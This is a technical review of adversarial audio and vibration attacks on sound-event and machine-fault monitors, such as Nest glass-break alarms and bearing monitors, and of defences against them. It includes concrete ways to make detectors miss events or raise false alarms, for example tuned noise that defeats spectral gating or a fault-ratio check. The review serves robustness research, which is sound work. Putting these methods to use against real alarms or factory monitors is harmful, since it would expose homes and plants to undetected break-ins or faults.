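People with access to the machine can mislead a monitor without using sound. In *Exposing Vulnerabilities*, Bezyrgiannidis, Polymeropoulos and colleagues (2025) misled a vibration monitor on a ventilator in a Greek fibre factory by making physical changes such as misaligning a sensor, loosening bolts or unbalancing the rotor. They chose changes that also happen by mistake during maintenance, so these changes can affect monitors that nobody is attacking.

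## Home glass-break and gunshot alarms trained on noise

An operator can defend a monitor against deliberately played noise by training it on noisy recordings or by removing noise before classification. In *Audio Attacks and Defenses against AED Systems*, Dos Santos and Nilizadeh (2021) tested both defences on neural networks for audio event detection (AED), which detect glass breaks, gunshots and other sounds that matter for security. They tested the defences only in software, but they also played noise through the air at commercial alarms, which few researchers have done.

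### Breaking glass in front of Nest devices

Some of Google's Nest home devices use Google's own networks to listen for breaking glass and alert the owner. Dos Santos and Nilizadeh treated these networks as black boxes. They broke real glass near the devices in quiet, with background noise, and with white noise, a steady hiss with equal power at every frequency. They also played recorded glass breaks through a loudspeaker. The last column of the table gives an exact 95% confidence interval, the range of true detection rates that fits each result reasonably well.

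| Sound | Detected | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real break, quiet | 6 of 18 | 33% | 13 to 59% |
| Real break, background noise | 2 of 18 | 11% | 1 to 35% |
| Real break, white noise | 1 of 12 | 8% | 0 to 38% |
| Break played through a loudspeaker | 0 of 15 | 0% | 0 to 22% |

Even without an attack, the devices missed two out of three breaks in quiet conditions. Noise seems to have made this worse, but the samples are too small to establish the size of the drop, or even that there was one. If noise had no effect, the probability of a difference at least this unlikely would be 0.23 for background noise against quiet and 0.19 for white noise against quiet (Fisher's exact test). Pooling the two kinds of noise (3 of 30 breaks detected) lowers the probability to 0.06, still above the usual threshold of 0.05. If the true detection rates were 33% in quiet and 11% in noise, the experiment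 would have needed about 50 breaks in each condition for an 80% chance of showing the difference. It would have needed more if several devices heard the same pane break, because those results would not be independent.

Loud enough noise is still likely to hide a glass break from an alarm, since it would hide one from a person too. The field test can't show how loud the noise has to be or how often it hides the break.

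### Why the played breaks failed

The difference between real and played breaks is the clearest result of the field test. If the devices responded equally to both, a split at least as uneven as 6 of 18 against 0 of 15 would occur about 2% of the time.

There are several possible explanations. A real break starts very abruptly and is very loud at close range, so a recording may clip its peaks. A small loudspeaker then reproduces the low thump of the impact weakly and may cut the highest frequencies. The played breaks may also have been too quiet. Or the devices may reject loudspeaker sound on purpose, to avoid false alarms from crime films. Software can make this distinction to some extent. In *Robust Audio Classification*, Bourahla developed four methods for telling television sound from other sound in a room, because broadcasts confuse voice-controlled devices. That work did not involve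 Nest devices, and Google's networks may not make this distinction.

Fifteen failures do not show that faking a break is impossible. A true success rate of 10% would produce fifteen failures in a row about one time in five, and ten attempts at that rate would have a 65% chance of causing at least one false alarm. Nobody had adjusted the recordings to compensate for the loudspeaker or optimised them against a network. Working in software, without loudspeaker playback, Ntalampiras found false alarms much easier to cause than misses on a similar surveillance task.

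This is even less reassuring for machine monitors. A fan's hum is steady and moderately loud, so a loudspeaker can reproduce it far better than the sound of a breaking window.

### Random noise is a weak substitute for an attack

Dos Santos and Nilizadeh call their first countermeasure adversarial training. It is noise augmentation: they mixed background or white noise into training recordings and trained the networks on the result. For a recording $x$ with the correct label $y$, noise augmentation chooses the network's weights $\theta$ to make the average error small over random noise $n$,

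$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{n}\left[\,\ell(f_\theta(x + n),\, y)\,\right]$$

where $f_\theta$ is the network and $\ell$ measures its error. Adversarial training replaces the average with the worst case, over every perturbation $\delta$ no larger than a limit $\varepsilon$:

$$\min_\theta \; \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \; \ell(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y)$$

In *Training Augmentation with Adversarial Examples for Robust Speech Recognition*, Sun, Yeh and colleagues (2018) also distinguish conventional augmentation, which transforms the data in ways fixed beforehand, from adversarial examples, which are generated from the model's current weights and change as those weights change.

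A network that tolerates loud hiss can still fail against a faint sound designed to fool it. Suppose a very simple classifier multiplies each of $N$ audio samples by a weight of the same size, positive or negative, and adds up the products. Random noise of amplitude $a$ raises the total at some samples and lowers it at others, so most of it cancels, and the typical shift is proportional to $a\sqrt{N}$. An attacker who knows the weights can use the same amplitude but choose each sample's sign so that they all push the total in the same direction, which makes the shift proportional to $aN$. For one second of sound at 16,000 samples a second, the attack is $\sqrt{16{,}000}$ or about 126 times as effective, and random noise would have to be 42 dB louder to match it. Real networks are not this simple, and a loudspeaker can't control every sample at the microphone, so the real gap will be smaller.

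### Noise on one class only

White noise added in software at a level of 0.05 made the gunshot network fail nearly every time. This level is not a signal-to-noise ratio (SNR). If it means amplitude as a fraction of full scale, the SNR would be 6 dB for an event recorded at an average amplitude of 0.1 and 20 dB for one at 0.5, so the same noise would be loud relative to the first event and fairly quiet relative to the second.

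According to the abstract, the countermeasures improved performance under attack by nearly fifty percent, "either in isolation or in combination". The paper has tables for noise training and for noise removal, but no figures for the two combined.

The noise-training experiment is flawed because Dos Santos and Nilizadeh added noise only to recordings that contained the event, in both the training and test sets. A network could therefore learn to raise an alarm whenever it detected hiss, and it would get every test answer right without using the sound of breaking glass. It is unknown whether the networks did this, and the scores can't rule it out. If they did, the training created a new weakness, because someone could set off the alarm by playing hiss in an empty room.

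Adding the same noise to both classes, at the same range of levels, would remove the shortcut with almost no extra effort. It would also allow the test to measure the rate of false alarms when noise is present and the event is not, which the original test left out. This rate matters more for a machine monitor than for a glass-break alarm, because a factory is noisy all day and a monitor that associates noise with faults would soon annoy its operators enough for them to switch it off.

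Even with that fixed, an attacker who knows about the training can choose a sound that was not in it. The networks were trained on white noise and recorded background noise, so the attacker might try music, a drill or running water. Concentrating the same power in a 500 Hz band would also make the level in that band 12 dB higher than it was with white noise spread over 8 kHz. *Parrot-Trained Adversarial Examples* (2023), a study of attacks on speaker recognition, found a similar limit even for true adversarial training. The robustness to noise-like attacks achieved in earlier work does not necessarily extend to attacks carried by environmental sounds. The suggested defence is to train on enough carrier sounds to cover their variety, which would mean including many different household sounds.

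### How spectral gating works

The second countermeasure removes noise before the recording reaches the network. *2-Dimensional spectral gating for denoising bioacoustics recordings* (2026) describes the general method, in which a spectral gate converts the recording to a time-frequency representation, estimates the noise in each frequency band, and masks the parts it classifies as noise. *High-Fidelity Noise Reduction with Differentiable Signal Processing* (2023) contrasts this with the older method of spectral subtraction, which removes the same amount of energy from a band in every frame. A gate turns a band down only in frames where its energy is low.

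The gate needs a threshold for each band. A common choice is

$$T = \mu + c\,\sigma$$

where $\mu$ is the average level of the noise in that band in decibels, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $c$ is a setting, often around 1.5. Ideally $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from a separate sample of the noise alone. A defender doesn't have a sample of the attacker's noise, so dos Santos and Nilizadeh used the recording as its own noise profile.

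This works when the event is short. Take a band that sits at 40 dB, except for a glass break at 70 dB that fills a tenth of the recording. The average is 43 dB, the standard deviation is 9 dB, and with $c = 1.5$ the threshold is 56.5 dB. The break passes and the background goes. If the loud sound fills 35% of the recording instead, the average rises to 50.5 dB, the standard deviation to 14.3 dB and the threshold to 72 dB, so the gate removes the loud sound as well. In this two-level case the loudness of the sound makes no difference. It survives only if the share $p$ of the recording that it fills satisfies

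$$p \le \frac{1}{1 + c^2}$$

which is 31% for $c = 1.5$.

Under white noise at a level of 0.05, the glass-break network with gating scored only 0.57. If that is accuracy on equal numbers of events and non-events, and the network raised no false alarms, it found 14% of the breaks. The gains reported for gating in the text also don't match the results table, so it is hard to give an average benefit. The weak result on glass is not very surprising, because after the first crash a glass break is a scatter of quiet, high tinkles, and steady hiss can raise the gate's threshold above many of them. The gate also can't separate sounds that share a band and a frame, so it lets hiss through along with the glass. And because white noise fluctuates, about 2% of its cells in a fine-grained spectrogram rise above a threshold of this kind by chance and remain as isolated specks, which may look a little like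 tinkling glass.

Removing noise can make detection worse even when there is no attacker. Souza, Moreira and Pulcinelli (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Denoising Methods for Deep Learning-Based Audio Event Detection*, compared three classical methods on recordings from a noisy pig barn, where the events include coughs and screams. They tuned and trained seven networks separately for each method, 560 models in all. Spectral subtraction lowered the mean average precision (a measure of how well a network ranks true events above others, with a maximum of 1) from 0.553 to 0.508. The best network, a transformer, accounted for most of the loss, dropping from 0.76 to 0.50, while the other six lost at most 0.06. They attribute this to the networks having learned to use the barn's constant noise as context, which imperfect filtering distorted. They did not test gating, which also alters the background.

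The benefits of noise training and gating may not add up. One reason is that the network is trained on noisy sound, but a gate at its input leaves gaps in the sound it receives. Training on gated noisy recordings would remove this mismatch, though the network would then become robust to what the gate leaves behind instead of to the noise.

### Getting past the gate

The networks faced fixed noise throughout. Dos Santos and Nilizadeh never let the attacker adapt to either countermeasure.

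Steady hiss is the easiest sound for a gate to remove, so an attacker who knows about the gate would not use it. Short bursts well above the background level pass through the gate for the same reason that a glass break does. The attacker can also make the gate delete the event itself. In the example above, the break fills 10% of the recording. If bursts of equal level in the same band fill another 25%, the total reaches 35% and the gate deletes both the break and the bursts. The attacker still has to be as loud as breaking glass in the bands that matter, which neighbours might notice.

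Someone testing a gated network can use BPDA instead of guessing at such tricks. The mask is a hard decision, so it has no useful gradient. With BPDA, the tester holds the mask fixed for one step, computes the gradient through the cells it keeps, then recomputes the mask. This takes a few extra lines of code, and a gate that has not withstood this attack would deserve little trust.

The gate works poorly on a machine that runs continuously, even without an attacker. A pump's hum or a bearing's whine fills the whole recording, so a gate that uses the recording as its own noise profile treats the machine's sound as noise. The operator could record a separate profile with the machine switched off, but that profile would contain the attack sound only if the attacker happened to be playing it then. Otherwise the gate would remove the ordinary factory noise and leave the attack.

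### Optimised attacks on newer detectors

Nobody seems to have published a test of an optimised attack sound against a sound-event detector trained on noise. The closest results come from work on speech and from detectors with some protection at the input.

Pizzi, Pizarro and Fischer (2024), in *Reassessing Noise Augmentation Methods in the Context of Adversarial Speech*, compared four designs of speech recogniser, each trained in three ways: with background noise, echoes and speed changes; with speed changes alone; and with no augmentation. The noisy training made the recognisers more robust to adversarial attacks as well as to noise. This is better evidence for noise training than anything in the glass-break study, though the noise was always combined with echoes, so the improvement may not be due to noise alone. Most attacks on a speech recogniser also have to produce a particular wrong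 sentence, while an attack on an alarm has to change only one decision.

In *Mirage Fools the Ear, Mute Hides the Truth*, Su, Jin and colleagues (2025) built a white-box attack on sound event detection that inserts or deletes a chosen event, such as a door opening, in a three-second stretch of a recording. They mixed in the adversarial sound using software, at an average SNR of about 20 dB for an older network, CRNN, and 14 dB for a newer one, ATST-SED. They then put simple defences in front of both networks. The table gives the share of targeted frames that the attack changed as intended.

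| Defence at the input | CRNN | ATST-SED |
|---|---|---|
| None | 82% | 92% |
| Added random noise | 80% | 81% |
| Median smoothing | 76% | 57% |
| Mean smoothing | 71% | 63% |
| Downsampling | 72% | 51% |

Random noise added at the input barely disturbed the attack on CRNN, and it nearly doubled the share of other frames that changed, from 5% to 9%. A network that had also trained on the noise might have done better. Su and colleagues did not adapt the attack to any of the defences, so an informed attacker would probably reach higher figures.

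Black-box attacks are less effective but can still succeed. In *Adversarial attacks and robustness in deep neural networks for sound event detection*, Alexandropoulos (2025) tested two gradient-free search methods on classifiers trained on two public datasets, UrbanSound8K, which includes gunshots, and ESC-50, which includes breaking glass. The best attack succeeded 76% of the time at 5 dB SNR. At 15 to 20 dB, success fell to between 40 and 50% on the weaker networks and below 20% on the stronger ones. A denoising autoencoder, a small network that learns to clean its input, cut the success rate by only 5 to 10%. Alexandropoulos also used it as a detector, flagging any recording whose label changed after cleaning. Every flagged recording was an attack, but the detector caught only about 34% of attacks.

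## Adversarial training of sound classifiers

Adversarial training adjusts the weights $\theta$ of a network $f_\theta$ to minimise its error $\ell$ under the worst permitted perturbation $\delta$, whereas noise augmentation uses random noise. In the min-max formula given earlier, the inner maximum represents the attacker and the outer minimum represents the training. That formula limited only the size of the perturbation, but the trainer can choose any set of permitted perturbations. This choice largely determines whether the training helps against sound played through a loudspeaker, because the training does not reliably protect against perturbations outside the set.

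### One training step

Nobody can compute the exact maximum for a large network, so training programs approximate it with projected gradient descent (PGD), the attack in many small steps that Ntalampiras used on machine monitors. If no value may change by more than $\varepsilon$, each step of the search is

$$\delta \leftarrow \text{clip}\left(\delta + \alpha \, \text{sign}\left(\nabla_\delta \, \ell(f_\theta(x + \delta),\, y)\right)\right)$$

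where $\alpha$ is the step size and "clip" moves any value outside the range from $-\varepsilon$ to $\varepsilon$ back to the nearest limit. A full training step on a batch of recordings goes as follows:

1. Start each recording's perturbation at a random point within the limits.
2. Apply the formula above, typically about ten times.
3. Compute the error on the perturbed recordings and adjust the weights to reduce it.
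4. Discard the perturbations, because the next batch will meet a network with different weights.

Each pass through the formula costs about as much as an ordinary training step, so ten passes make training about eleven times as expensive.

A small example shows what a network gains and loses from adversarial training. Suppose a monitor can detect a pump fault from either of two frequency bands. A fault raises the level of the high band by only 0.6 dB, but that level has a standard deviation of just 0.1 dB between clips. It raises the low band by 6 dB, where the standard deviation is 3 dB. The monitor sets its threshold halfway between the healthy and faulty levels, and the attacker can shift both bands up or down by a fixed amount.

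| Band used | Accuracy without attack | Attack of 1 dB | Attack of 4 dB |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 99.9% | 0% | 0% |
| Low | 84% | 75% | 37% |

Ordinary training leads the network to rely on the high band, which almost always indicates the correct class. Training against shifts of 1 dB makes it rely on the low band instead, which lowers clean accuracy by 16 percentage points but raises accuracy under attack from 0 to 75%. Training against shifts of 4 dB helps little, because an attack of that size moves a typical clip of either class past the midpoint between the two.

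In tests published in 2020 on two standard collections of environmental sounds, attacks with no cap on the perturbation could still fool adversarially trained networks more than 90% of the time, though the training probably made the attacker use larger perturbations.

Later results conflict on whether adversarial training reduces clean accuracy. *On Adversarial Robustness of Audio Classifiers* (2023) reports robustness with no such loss. Its training used APGD, a version of PGD that adjusts its own step size. On a collection of city sounds, adding CutMix, which joins parts of two clips to make a new training example, further improved robustness. The loss may depend on the size of the training perturbations. Small ones can act as extra training data, while large ones make the network lose useful detail, as in the pump example.

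The same work links the limit on a perturbation to its SNR, which makes digital results easier to compare with a played attack. If no sample may change by more than $\varepsilon$ and the recording has an average (root-mean-square) amplitude $A$, then

$$\text{SNR} \ge 20 \log_{10} \frac{A}{\varepsilon}$$

For a recording with an average amplitude of 0.1 of full scale, a limit of 0.002 keeps every perturbation at least 34 dB below the machine's sound. An attack at 10 dB SNR needs a limit of at least 0.032, about 16 times as large, so training at the smaller limit includes no perturbations close to that loud.

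### Changes that a loudspeaker can't make

The mismatch involves how the perturbations were applied as well as their size. The 2020 tests perturbed the spectrogram directly, as Ntalampiras did, but a loudspeaker can't change one spectrogram cell without affecting its neighbours.

With the settings used for MIMII, each frame starts halfway through the previous one, so nearly every sample of an added sound affects two frames. A click briefly covers nearly all frequencies, while a pure tone stays in one narrow band from frame to frame. Echoes spread a sound over more frames. In a room where sound takes half a second to fall by 60 dB, it falls by about 4 dB between one frame and the next, so a short burst stays within 20 dB of its peak for about five frames.

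Adversarial training with small, independent changes to spectrogram cells includes many patterns that no loudspeaker could produce, such as reductions in energy across a whole band. Training the network to resist them may reduce its accuracy on clean recordings. This training also omits the large, connected changes that a loudspeaker makes easily. An attack at 10 dB SNR can raise a quiet band by more than 10 dB for the whole recording, which a perturbation limit of 1 dB per cell excludes.

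One difference that could favour the defender is that added sound raises the average energy in a band. A network trained only against realistic additions could therefore learn to treat unusually high energy as a sign of a fault and never as a sign of health. Hiding a noisy fault would then be difficult, because every added sound would make an alarm more likely. However, the network would raise more false alarms, and it would be no better at detecting faults that make a machine quieter, such as a fan that moves less air because part of a blade has broken off.

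### Training on sounds that could be played

To match the threat, the training program has to perturb the signal sent to the loudspeaker and simulate everything between there and the spectrogram. The objective becomes

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{d \in D} \; \mathbb{E}_{h,\tau}\left[\,\ell(f_\theta(x + h * d_\tau),\, y)\right]\right]$$

Here $D$ contains the signals within a loudness limit, $d_\tau$ is the chosen signal delayed by $\tau$, and $h$ is a path from loudspeaker to microphone. The average over paths and delays is inside the maximum because the attacker must choose a sound before knowing exactly when it will arrive or how the room will change it. Placing the average outside would train the network against an attacker who recomputes the sound for each path and delay. Such an attacker is harder to resist and not very realistic.

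The paths should include responses measured around the actual machine, simulated responses to fill the gaps, and the responses of a range of loudspeakers. Small loudspeakers are weak at low frequencies, so leaving out their response would waste training on attacks that they could not play. The delays should cover at least one full cycle of the machine. The attacks should range in loudness from a level that people nearby would miss, perhaps 20 dB below the machine, up to the level of the machine itself. Healthy and faulty recordings need the same treatment, or the network could learn the shortcut that spoiled the glass-break experiment.

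The amount of computation grows quickly. With ten search steps and eight random combinations of path and delay in each, every weight update needs about 80 extra passes through the network. An attacker who doesn't know the timing needs a universal attack sound anyway, so the trainer could instead keep a pool of such sounds and improve them gradually. The calculation that updates the weights can also supply the gradient for improving the sound, so this takes little more computation than ordinary training. However, the network may become robust to the sounds in the pool but stay vulnerable to others. Testing would need attack sounds computed from scratch against the trained network, in rooms not used in training.

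Nobody seems to have published a machine monitor trained this way. Yakura and Sakuma averaged over room responses to strengthen an attack on speech recognition, so the necessary tools have existed since 2018.

Anomaly detectors are a further problem because they train only on normal recordings. Adversarial training can search for added sounds that make normal clips trigger false alarms, but it can't search for sounds that hide a fault without faulty clips. Training the detector to accept normal clips with loud additions also widens the range of sound it accepts, which may let real faults through. An operator with a few faulty recordings could keep them out of the ordinary training and use them to check whether the detector now misses faults.

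### Networks trained against filters

Dettmer, Bosman and colleagues (2026), in *Audio Classification Models Are Vulnerable to Filter Perturbations*, trained networks against changes that come closer to real acoustics. Their attack multiplies each band of the mel spectrogram by one number and keeps that number constant over the whole recording, much as a different microphone or room would. For a spectrogram $x$ with bands $i$ and frames $j$,

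$$x'_{ij} = h_i \, x_{ij}, \qquad 1 - \varepsilon \le h_i \le 1 + \varepsilon$$

If the spectrogram holds amplitudes, $\varepsilon = 0.1$ allows changes of just under 1 dB in either direction, and $\varepsilon = 0.5$ allows cuts of up to 6 dB and boosts of up to 3.5 dB. At $\varepsilon = 1$ the filter can silence a band.

The filter attack was tested on two networks, the transformer PaSST and the older convolutional network CNN14, using environmental sounds (ESC-50), spoken commands and musical notes. The attacker could adjust only 128 numbers for PaSST and 64 for CNN14, compared with thousands of cells in an ordinary spectrogram attack. Accuracy fell clearly even for small $\varepsilon$. All the networks had been trained with several kinds of augmentation, including random changes in volume and mixtures of two clips, so variety in the training data had not made them robust. On ESC-50 and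 the spoken commands, the optimised filters did significantly more damage than a random search within the same limits.

Dettmer and colleagues then trained PaSST adversarially at ten values of $\varepsilon$ from 0.1 to 1. Even the smallest value made the network much more accurate under attack. Accuracy on clean audio fell slightly, and fell further as $\varepsilon$ increased. Robustness declined once the test filters exceeded the limit used in training. Training took up to ten times as long on the two larger datasets. ESC-50 remained the easiest to attack, perhaps because only 1,200 of its clips were available for training. This could be a problem for machine monitoring, where operators often have far fewer recordings of any one fault.

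The robust scores may be too high because the attack does not always find the best filter. At $\varepsilon = 1$ an attacker can set every band to zero and erase the recording, which should reduce any classifier to guessing, but the search did not reliably find this solution. One possible reason lies in the published formula for the search. It adds up the gradient over the frames of each band with equal weight, whereas the exact derivative with respect to the filter is

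$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h_i} = \sum_j x_{ij} \, \frac{\partial \ell}{\partial x'_{ij}}$$

The exact version gives loud frames more weight than quiet ones because the filter multiplies them, so the equal-weight sum can have the wrong sign for some bands. The robustness tests also used the same attack that the networks had trained on. A stronger search with several random starting points would give a better estimate of their true robustness.

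When a machine makes a steady sound, adding a steady attack sound has almost the same effect as applying a filter that only amplifies. To raise the amplitude in a band by 10%, an attacker whose sound is not synchronised with the machine has to add 21% of the machine's power in that band, which is about 7 dB below the machine's level. The attacker cannot reduce a band unless the monitor normalises each clip, in which case raising the other bands has the same effect. Training against filters could therefore give a fan or pump monitor useful protection with moderate effort. It would be less suitable for valves, because a steady sound fills the pauses between clicks, which a filter cannot do.

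Filters could also imitate some of the physical interference that Bezyrgiannidis and colleagues used against a ventilator's vibration monitor. A misaligned sensor responds unevenly to different frequencies, so training on filtered vibration recordings might prepare a network for it. But a filter can't imitate an unbalanced rotor, which changes the vibration at its source. A "physical attack" in fault diagnosis can thus be quite different from a played sound, and robustness to one gives little reason to expect robustness to the other.

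### Guarantees and how far they reach

Dettmer and colleagues point out that accuracy under attack is only an upper bound on true robust accuracy. A network that withstands one attack on a recording may still fail under another. If an attack defeats a monitor on 30 of 100 clips, the monitor is robust on at most 70. Formal verification gives a lower bound. If a verifier proves that no permitted perturbation can change the decision on 40 of the clips, the monitor is robust on between 40 and 70.

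One way to verify a network is to pass ranges through it instead of single values. Suppose a unit computes $2a - b$, and the attacker can move $a$ between 0.9 and 1.1 and $b$ between 0.4 and 0.6. The result lies between 1.2 and 1.8, so it stays positive whatever the attacker does. In a deep network the ranges widen from layer to layer until they include both answers, and the proof fails even where the network is robust. Filters should be easier to verify than arbitrary changes because they have few adjustable numbers. Dettmer and colleagues recommend this as future work.

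Randomised smoothing provides a different kind of guarantee and works with any network. The monitor makes many copies of the recording, adds fresh random noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ to each sample of each copy, classifies them all and returns the most common label. If a share $p$ of the noisy copies gets that label, no perturbation can change the result as long as its total size stays below

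$$R = \sigma \, \Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ is the inverse of the normal distribution function (2.33 for $p = 0.99$). The total size is the square root of the sum of the squared changes to all samples. The guarantee works because a perturbation shifts the whole cloud of noisy copies. In the worst case, a shift of size $r$ reduces the share from $p$ to $\Phi(\Phi^{-1}(p) - r/\sigma)$, which remains above one half until $r$ reaches $R$.

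This guarantee is useful against attacks played aloud because it covers every signal of the given size that reaches the microphone. The defender doesn't have to know anything about the room, the loudspeaker or the attacker's method.

Unfortunately the radius is tiny compared with an audible attack. The monitor can only estimate $p$ from a finite number of copies. If it classifies 100,000 copies and they all agree, it can be 99.9% confident that $p$ is at least 0.99993, which gives $R = 3.8\,\sigma$. An attack at 10 dB SNR on a one-second clip with 16,000 samples has a total size of

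$$A \sqrt{0.1 \times 16{,}000} = 40\,A$$

where $A$ is the average amplitude of the machine's sound. Covering it requires $\sigma$ to be at least 10.5 times $A$, so the monitor would have to recognise the machine through white noise 20 dB louder than the machine itself. The table shows the best possible guarantee for other noise levels.

| Smoothing noise | Loudest attack covered, one-second clip | Loudest attack covered, ten-second clip |
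|---|---|---|
| 10 dB quieter than the machine | 40 dB SNR | 50 dB SNR |
| As loud as the machine | 30 dB SNR | 40 dB SNR |
| 10 dB louder | 20 dB SNR | 30 dB SNR |
| 20 dB louder | 10 dB SNR | 20 dB SNR |

Longer clips weaken the guarantee because the attacker's total perturbation grows with the length of the recording while the radius does not. Running a network 100,000 times per clip is also impractical for continuous monitoring, and using only 1,000 copies shrinks the radius to about $2.5\,\sigma$.

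A monitor of a steadily running machine could get a more useful guarantee by classifying only the average level in each of 64 bands. An attack then changes 64 numbers instead of 16,000. One that follows the machine's spectrum at 10 dB SNR raises each level by about 0.4 dB, for a total (Euclidean) size of 3.3 dB. The guaranteed radius can't exceed half the distance between the healthy and faulty spectra. A fault that raises one band by 6 dB therefore allows a radius of at most 3 dB, just short of the 3.3 dB needed, while a fault that raises four bands by 6 dB allows up to 6 dB. An attacker who put all the power into a quiet band, raising it by 10 dB, would still be well outside the guarantee. These radii are calculated upper limits, and normal variation in the machine would lower them.

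Smoothing can still make attacks harder where it guarantees nothing. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) adapted it to speech, where taking the most common answer is awkward because two noisy copies rarely produce the same sentence. The system cleans the noisy copies with speech enhancement and combines their transcripts using ROVER, which aligns them and takes a vote on each word. It withstood strong attacks tailored to the defence whenever the added noise was inaudible, and only very high distortion broke it. This is good evidence about faint perturbations. A machine monitor returns a single label and could use a simple vote, but its attacker can use audible sound, since even a fairly loud addition may pass unnoticed in a noisy factory.

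### Different weights in every device

The methods described so far all try to make one network harder to attack. DivNet, which Ying Meng and Qiang Zeng of George Mason University presented at the MobiSys conference in 2026, instead gives each device a slightly different network, so that a sound made to attack one fails on the others. It was designed for speech recognition. The Polish technology site Spider's Web describes how it works in *Bot może usłyszeć polecenie, którego ty nie słyszysz. Konieczna nowa ochrona*. DivNet looks for weights that can be changed to disrupt attacks with little effect on how the network recognises ordinary speech. After this analysis, each new variant takes a few milliseconds to produce, needs no retraining, and recognises speech as quickly as the original. A manufacturer could also replace the variant on a device from time to time.

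Meng and Zeng tested the defence on recognisers including Wav2Vec2 and DeepSpeech, using attacks mixed digitally and attacks played aloud. Attacks made for the original model succeeded far less often against the variants, which remained accurate on normal speech. In one demonstration, the original recognised a hidden command to unlock a door, but two variants did not.

Such a defence may succeed unusually easily in speech recognition. *SoK* (2020) tried to transfer optimised attacks between recognisers that differed only in the random seed used for training, and none produced the attacker's chosen sentence on the second recogniser. Attacks failed to transfer even between two models trained with the same seed, because graphics processors introduce small random differences. Attacks on machine monitors don't have to produce a particular sentence, so they could transfer much better, and DivNet's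 results on speech may overstate how well it would protect monitors.

The number of possible variants also matters less than whether they make different mistakes. According to Spider's Web, the number exceeds the estimated number of atoms in the observable universe, about $10^{80}$. Two permitted values for each of 266 weights are enough to reach that number, and networks of this kind have millions of weights.

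The important test is whether DivNet resists an attacker who optimises one sound against $K$ variants at once. This attack is a form of expectation over transformation in which the random element is the choice of variant. An attacker who has the original model and knows the method can produce variants as easily as the manufacturer can, and one who doesn't could buy several devices and extract their weights. The published account of the tests describes only attacks made for the original model, so DivNet's resistance to this attacker is unknown. Researchers could measure it by optimising sounds against 10, 100 and 1,000 variants and testing each sound on variants left out of its optimisation. If success on the unseen variants rises steadily with $K$, the variants share too many mistakes for their differences to be an effective defence.

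If DivNet passes such a test, it would mainly protect large fleets. A company with hundreds of identical pump monitors would no longer risk losing all of them to a single sound. DivNet would do less to protect an individual pump, because an attacker who can copy the weights from its monitor, or play sounds beside it and watch for alarms, can tailor the attack to that monitor's variant.

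## Frequency filters and recompression checks against an in-band attack

Retraining a network takes effort, so an operator may prefer to work on the recording instead. Two methods do this with almost no effort. A frequency filter removes the frequencies that the monitored sound doesn't use, along with any attack sound there. A transform-and-compare check makes an altered copy of the recording, for example by compressing it to MP3, and raises a flag if the network's outputs for the two versions differ too much. Both work well against perturbations designed without these defences in mind, but they are much less effective against an attack that uses the same frequencies as the monitored sound.

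### What a filter leaves in place

A low-pass filter keeps the frequencies below a cutoff, and a band-pass filter keeps those between two cutoffs. Unlike a spectral gate, a fixed filter treats every recording the same way. The usual argument for filtering is that optimised perturbations have much of their energy at high frequencies. *Speech Tokenizers are Vulnerable* (2026) gives this reason for using resampling as a test defence, since lowering the sample rate removes high frequencies. The search puts energy there because it follows the gradient, and a plain limit on loudness does not keep it away from frequencies where the original sound is weak.

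A filter multiplies the amplitude at each frequency $f$ by a fixed factor $G(f)$. If the machine has power $P_m(f)$ at that frequency and the attack has power $P_a(f)$, their ratio after filtering is

$$\frac{G(f)^2 \, P_m(f)}{G(f)^2 \, P_a(f)} = \frac{P_m(f)}{P_a(f)}$$

wherever $G(f)$ is not zero. The filter therefore can't weaken the attack relative to the machine at any frequency it keeps. It has to keep the frequencies that reveal the fault, so any attack sound at those frequencies reaches the network too.

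### A bearing tone

Suppose a ball bearing has a pit in its outer ring. Each ball strikes the pit as it passes, which produces a tone at

$$f = \frac{n}{2} \, f_r \left(1 - \frac{d}{D}\right)$$

where $n$ is the number of balls, $f_r$ is the number of shaft turns per second, $d$ is the diameter of a ball and $D$ is the diameter of the circle through the balls' centres. (This version assumes that the balls press straight outwards.) With eight balls, 30 turns a second and $d/D = 0.2$, the tone is at 96 Hz. Real monitors use features of this kind. The bearing classifier attacked in *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks on Condition-Based Maintenance Capabilities* (2021) had twelve inputs computed from vibration, including the frequency and amplitude of the strongest peak.

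A simple monitor might first apply a low-pass filter with a cutoff of 1 kHz. It would then divide the power in a narrow band around 96 Hz by the power in the bands on either side, and report a fault if the ratio exceeds 6 dB.

| Situation | Power at 96 Hz | Power in each neighbouring band | Ratio | Report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy | 1 | 1 | 0 dB | Normal |
| Damaged | 10 | 1 | 10 dB | Fault |
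| Damaged, attack adds 2 to each neighbour | 10 | 3 | 5.2 dB | Normal |
| Healthy, attack adds 3.5 at 96 Hz | 4.5 | 1 | 6.5 dB | Fault |

The filter changes none of these numbers. If the machine's total power is 400 units, both attacks are about 20 dB below it. If half of the machine's power lies above 1 kHz, the filter removes that half but none of the attack, so the overall SNR falls from 20 to 17 dB.

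A much narrower filter would prevent more missed faults. If the monitor kept only the band at 96 Hz and compared it with a fixed level, noise in the neighbouring bands would no longer hide the fault, so the attacker would have to cancel the tone. Low tones are the easiest to cancel, but the balls in a bearing slip a little, which changes the tone's frequency. If the frequency shifts by 1 Hz, a steady cancelling tone goes from opposing the fault tone to reinforcing it in half a second. However, this monitor would recognise only one kind of damage at one shaft speed, and anyone could still set off a false alarm by playing a 96 Hz tone.

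### An attack made from the data's own frequencies

Researchers at the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory built an attack to survive filtering. DeSmet, Girard and colleagues (2023) report the results in *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*. An earlier paper of the same name, by Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022), describes the work in more detail. Universal attacks like this one already existed for audio. *Universal Adversarial Audio Perturbations* reports success rates above 83% against classifiers of speech and environmental sound, with the mixing done in software.

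The new element is a penalty on unusual frequencies. If $X(f)$ and $V(f)$ are the spectra of the original recording and the attack, training the attack adds to its cost

$$\sum_f \max\left(0,\; |X(f) + V(f)| - 2\,|X(f)|\right)$$

The penalty applies wherever the attack more than doubles the original amplitude, a rise of 6 dB. For the last fifth of training, the comparison uses a logarithmic scale, so quiet frequencies also count.

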